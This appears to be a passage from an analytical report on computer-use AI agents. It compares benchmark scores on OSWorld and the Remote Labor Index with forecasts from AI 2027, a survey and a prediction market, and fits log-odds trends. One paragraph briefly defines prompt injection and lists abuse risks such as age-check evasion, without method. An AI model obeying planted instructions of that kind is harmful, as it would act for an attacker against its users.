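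The new test doesn't isolate GUI skill either. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to programs, while Opus 4.7 split its work about evenly between those methods and the GUI.

Scores rose quickly after June, but the published figures use different task sets and grading. The *OSWorld 2.0* page from Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 twice at its highest effort setting. The Fable 5.1 launch results come from Anthropic's table as quoted by Vellum, an AI software company. Steel.dev notes that Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for that run. The "offline" set contains only tasks that work without internet access.

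| Model | Reported by | Version and tasks | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | 2.0, June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher entry | 2.0 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower entry | 2.0 | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0, August release, modified | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI | 2.0, August release, offline | — | 70.2% |
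| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 2.0, August release, modified | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2.0, August release, offline | — | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic | 2.1, offline | — | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 2.1, offline | — | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 2.1, offline | — | 89.3% |

The two Snorkel AI entries for Opus 5 differ by 13 points in full completion, possibly in part because some tasks are missing. The higher entry, 44.33%, matches 43 out of 97 tasks but no whole number out of 108. If the other 11 counted as failures, the rate would be 39.8%. The lower entry, 31.43%, matches 33 out of 105. Even the lower entry is well above Opus 4.8's 20.6%, so the improvement is real, but its size is uncertain by ten points or more.

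GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, not the share of tasks it finished. OpenAI put its time at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. Astra's time is less than half the human median of 1.6 hours per task across the full benchmark, but the human figure is for completed tasks, while Astra may leave some unfinished.

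The newest figures, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page of November 2026, use version 2.1 of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's partial score is 6.9 points higher on that page than in OpenAI's run on version 2.0, and Fable 5.1's is 5.6 points higher than its earlier one. Some of Fable 5.2's 89.3% is therefore probably due to the new version or the test settings. Its 5.8-point lead over Fable 5.1 in the same table is better evidence of progress.

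### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whether agents can do work that people have paid for. It has 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* entry, or an average of at least 25 hours each. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with one from a paid professional. The score is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good. The best agent at the index's introduction scored 2.5%, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* summary.

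Several models have scores on both tests. Hills's *Researchers Find AI Agents Fail at Most Real-World Remote Work Tasks* gives the 2025 index figure for Sonnet 4.5, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the three 2026 index figures. R&D World (2026) reported the OSWorld-Verified score for GPT-5.5, which is OpenAI's own figure.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Remote Labor Index |
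|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | 16.1% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them differ greatly. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are 1.6 points apart on OSWorld-Verified, or about six tasks, while Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8. By mid-2026, OSWorld could no longer measure a difference that would matter a lot to someone paying for the work.

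Poor computer use doesn't explain the whole lag. An agent can fail a project because it can't operate the 3D software, or because it operates the software well but makes an ugly model, and the index counts both as failures. Agents can also do some of the projects largely in code. The lag does show that passing most of a set of two-minute tasks was poor evidence that a model could deliver a finished piece of work.

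That gap has since narrowed fast. In Anthropic's November 2026 table, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

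## Forecasts compared with what happened

Alongside its October 2024 result, Anthropic wrote that computer use would "rapidly improve", that releasing it early was safer than waiting, and that AI systems could become capable software engineers without it. Anthropic gave no number or date for any of these expectations.

### Anthropic's expectations

Anthropic expected computer use to become faster, more reliable, more useful, and easier to set up for people with little programming experience. Reliability certainly rose, as Claude models went from 35.6% to 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified with a 100-step limit between early 2025 and the summer of 2026. The evidence on speed is thinner, though in OpenAI's simulation on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about half as long per task as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

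The case for an early release rested on Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, tiers of protection matched to how dangerous a model could be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only level 2. Anthropic thought computer use mainly let a model apply skills it already had, so its immediate concerns were ordinary abuse and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads. Its testers also considered mass account creation, evasion of age checks and abusive form filling, and judged none of these risks imminent. If Anthropic had waited, it would have first met such problems in a model that was already dangerous for other reasons.

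Such models arrived in 2025, when Anthropic moved to level 3. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) connects this change with the models' growing ability to help make biological weapons. The early release therefore gave Anthropic at most 14 months of experience with less dangerous models. It is hard to tell whether that experience made the later ones safer, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had waited.

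The third expectation has held up best. Anthropic used software engineering tests as an early warning of dangerous autonomy, and concluded that visual computer use did not seem to be "on the critical path" to the skills those tests covered. The October 2024 model solved 49.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, by searching, editing and running code, more than three times its OSWorld score. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified in May 2025, according to a comment under the forum post *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), but completed 41.4% of OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps.

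Progress in coding clearly did not depend on GUI skill. If anything, coding ability helped with GUI tasks, since a model can complete almost half of OSWorld by writing scripts.

### Two forecasts in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, gives two OSWorld forecasts in its footnotes. Manuel reproduced the footnotes on the Effective Altruism Forum. The scenario forecast that computer-using agents would score 65% in mid-2025, up from 38% for OpenAI's Operator agent, and that Agent-1, a fictional model released to the public in early 2026, would score 80%.

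The team relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores to forecast 2025 and 2026. Its footnotes give inconsistent figures for the human level, with 70% for a skilled non-expert in the first and 80% in the second.

The scenario's fictional company finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025, but the 80% figure appears only in the passage on early 2026. Some readers nevertheless credit the scenario with a further forecast, that a company would reach 80% privately in December 2025.

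In mid-July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* put the best OSWorld score at 45.2%, about 20 points below the 65% that *AI 2027* had forecast for mid-2025. OpenAI had just announced ChatGPT agent, a successor to Operator, without giving an OSWorld score, and the post cited the omission as a sign that the new agent had not reached 65%. A co-author of *AI 2027* replied that "mid 2025" meant the end of August, two-thirds of the way through the year. He accepted that the shortfall was a reason to expect slightly slower progress.

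Even with the extra six weeks, the forecast of 65% was too high. At the end of August, the best result on the organisers' list, as Yutori reproduces it, was 60.8%, from CoACT-1, a framework that ran code and was allowed 150 steps. The best model working from screenshots alone scored 43.9%. Agent S3 passed 65% on 4 October, five weeks late, by choosing from ten attempts. The first single model to pass 65% was Claude Opus 4.5, about three months late, with 66.3% in Anthropic's own test in November.

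The second forecast did much better. The co-author counts "early 2026" as ending on 30 April, and Holo3 averaged 80.4% on 20 April. But Holo3 is a specialist, and Agent-1 was supposed to be good at many things. The first general model above 80% on the organisers' list was Coasty CUA v1, with 82.8% on 1 July, but it could run code as well as click. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July, scoring 80.7% without running code. Anthropic had reported 85.0% for Fable 5 in June.

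Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, may also have met the deadline. It existed by April and scored 79.6% or 85.4%, depending on the harness. But access to it was restricted, and the scenario described a public release. The 80% forecast was either right or a month or two early, depending on which of these models counts.

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, has graded the scenario's predictions twice. In February 2026, it estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. This figure is an average across categories, which the group used because nearly half of the individual predictions concerned computing power and it did not want them to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%.

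Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. It excludes the mid-2025 benchmark predictions because they are old, so the missed prediction of 65% no longer counts against the scenario. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the change in what the group graded.

### A survey and a market

AI Digest, a publication that Lifland co-founded, ran a survey on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers of the survey's 421 participants. Most of them came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The best OSWorld score was 24.5% when the participants made their forecasts, and their median forecast for the end of the year was 60%.

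Even this group's median forecast was too low. Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3%, which matches Opus 4.5's score, and later corrected it to 72.6%, which matches Agent S3's score when it selects from ten attempts. The median was 6 points below the first figure and 13 below the second.

Optimists in the survey tended to see OSWorld as an engineering problem that more staff and effort would solve. Pessimists argued that it required visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI considers the pessimists' argument overstated because much of the benchmark can be done without a GUI, which few people knew when the survey ran. The pessimists may still have been right that the models lacked those skills.

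Many participants recognised how uncertain they were. Of the 127 who gave a valid 80% range for OSWorld, 85.8% gave one that included the outcome. That share could be different for an outcome of 72.6%, because Epoch AI's discussion of the ranges still uses the 66.3% figure.

Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better overall on the five benchmark questions than those who expected them later. The group did not underestimate AI on every benchmark, since its median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, above the actual result of 80.9%.

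Manifold, a prediction market, used the same OSWorld question and criteria. *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* gives a 21% chance to a score between 70% and 80%, 37% to a higher score and 43% to a lower one (the total is 101% because of rounding). The median is about 74%, close to the 72.6% outcome. But the odds are undated, and the same forecast would deserve less credit if it were made near the end of the year than in January.

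The criteria excluded systems with "unfair advantages over human baseliners". Agent S3 chose the best of ten attempts, which the students had not been allowed to do, so arguably it should not have counted. Without it, Opus 4.5's 66.3% would have put the outcome in the band below.

| Forecast | Deadline | Predicted | Best model from screenshots alone | Best system of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
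| *AI 2027*, first forecast | End of August 2025 | 65% | 43.9% | 60.8% |
| AI Digest survey, median | End of 2025 | 60% | 66.3% | 72.6% |
| Manifold market, median | End of 2025 | About 74% | 66.3% | 72.6% |
| *AI 2027*, second forecast | End of April 2026 | 80% | 80.4% | 80.4% |

The table leaves out Mythos Preview's revised score and TheAGI Company's 76.26%, which the organisers do not list.

A sceptical commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* expected OSWorld scores to level off near 70% and the benchmark to deteriorate over time, because its scripts made fixed assumptions about websites that kept changing. The scripts did have this fault, but only about 10% of the tasks depend on live sites, and the organisers released a corrected edition within weeks of the post. A year later, scores were at 86% to 90%, well above the forecast.

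### Extending the trend

A forecaster working from the October 2024 score also needed an earlier one, because a single score gives no rate of change. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, are more useful than percentages here, because a rising straight line drawn through percentages eventually passes 100%. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and when they rise steadily, the odds double at regular intervals.

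The best screenshot-only score was Gemini Pro Vision's 5.80% in April 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 14.9% in October. The log-odds of the best score rose from −2.79 to −1.74 in just over six months, or about 0.16 a month. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives 82%, close to Fable 5's 86.0%. But a forecaster could equally have measured the trend from Claude 3 Opus's 2.42%, which would have given 99%.

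The 82% forecast was also partly lucky. Both starting scores came from 15-step runs, while Fable 5 had 100 steps. The same line gives 53% for September 2025, but Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% in 15 steps. The forecast was too high for the test as run in 2024, and the higher step limit made up the difference.

A line through later results fits better. With 100 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9%, so the log-odds rose by 1.121, from −0.593 to 0.528. The dates in the models' version names, 19 February and 29 September 2025, are 7.3 months apart. The log-odds therefore rose by 0.154 a month, which means the odds doubled every 4.5 months (ln 2 divided by 0.154).

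| Model | Date | On the line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 23% | 22.0% (50 steps, original tasks) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 35.6% (used to draw it) | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 46% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 62.9% (used to draw it) | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 78% | 72.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 86% | 86.0% |

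The line is within about a point of the scores at both ends, 20 months apart, and 4 to 6 points above the scores of the two Sonnet models that were not used to draw it. This is weak evidence of a law, though it looks impressive for two data points.

The main problem is that the two points were chosen after the results were known. A forecaster in the summer of 2025 would have had the scores of 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4, which imply a rise in log-odds of only 0.089 a month. Extending that trend gives 69% for June 2026, 17 points too low. The estimate also depends on the step budget. With a limit of 15 steps, 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 scored 27.1% and 42.9%, so the odds of success doubled in about seven months instead of four and a half.

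The match with October 2024 is also less exact than it appears, because it relies on comparing a 50-step run on the original tasks with 100-step runs on the corrected tasks, which kept changing.

A forecast in ordinary log-odds treats 100% as the maximum score, but faulty tasks probably make 100% impossible. If the maximum were 92%, the same two scores would give a forecast of 83% for June 2026, three points below Fable 5's score. Without this correction, the forecast reaches 94% by December 2026, which may be more than the scoring scripts allow.

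Log-odds help explain why *AI 2027* missed its first target and came close on its second. Going from 38% to 65% between April and August 2025 required the log-odds to rise by about 0.22 a month, while going from 65% to 80% over the next eight months required only 0.10 a month. The scenario expected too much of the progress in the first few months, but the total rise it expected by the spring of 2026 was about right.

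### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a person needs. This measure has no fixed ceiling, because researchers can always devise longer tasks once a model completes all the two-minute ones.

The AI Futures Project used METR's measurements of coding tasks to grade its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and the result depends on which trajectory is treated as the forecast. The length of coding task that models complete 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the group originally published, which contained a graphing error.

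Time horizons for coding are a poor guide to computer use, but the two editions of OSWorld allow a rough estimate of a computer-use horizon. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, where the median task took students under two minutes. On the OSWorld 2.0 workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, it fully completed no more than 24%. The task length at which it would succeed half the time is presumably in between. The range is wide, and the newer test's stricter grading probably lowers its upper end.

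Longer time horizons are also hard to translate into real-world effects. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* lists this among the "huge weaknesses" of using horizons to predict when AI will replace human programmers. Nobody knows what length of task would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will accelerate. The group now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and uses company revenue as a further check. OSWorld results are even harder to translate into real-world effects, because no score corresponds to being able to do an office job.

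### From scores to use

Predictions about how people would use these agents fared differently from predictions about scores. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman thought the first agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. As Newport's title indicates, agents did not join the workforce in 2025.

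*AI 2027* was closer on the everyday use of agents than on the mid-2025 score. It described agents that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses but struggled to gain widespread use, while coding agents began to transform programming. An autumn 2025 review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that agents could buy things through Shopify and Etsy, but not yet through DoorDash, and that most people had not started using them.

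The AI Futures Project also judged the prediction correct. ChatGPT agent, whose launch material showed it booking a trip on Expedia, had struggled to attract users. By September 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

A forecaster who got the OSWorld score right could still have been wrong about the product. Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only as fast as pessimists predict. It thinks the survey largely supports him, with the large exception of revenue. Participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

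That total combines revenue from computer use, chat, coding and everything else the companies sell. Few people were using computer-use agents, so the money more likely came from the other products.
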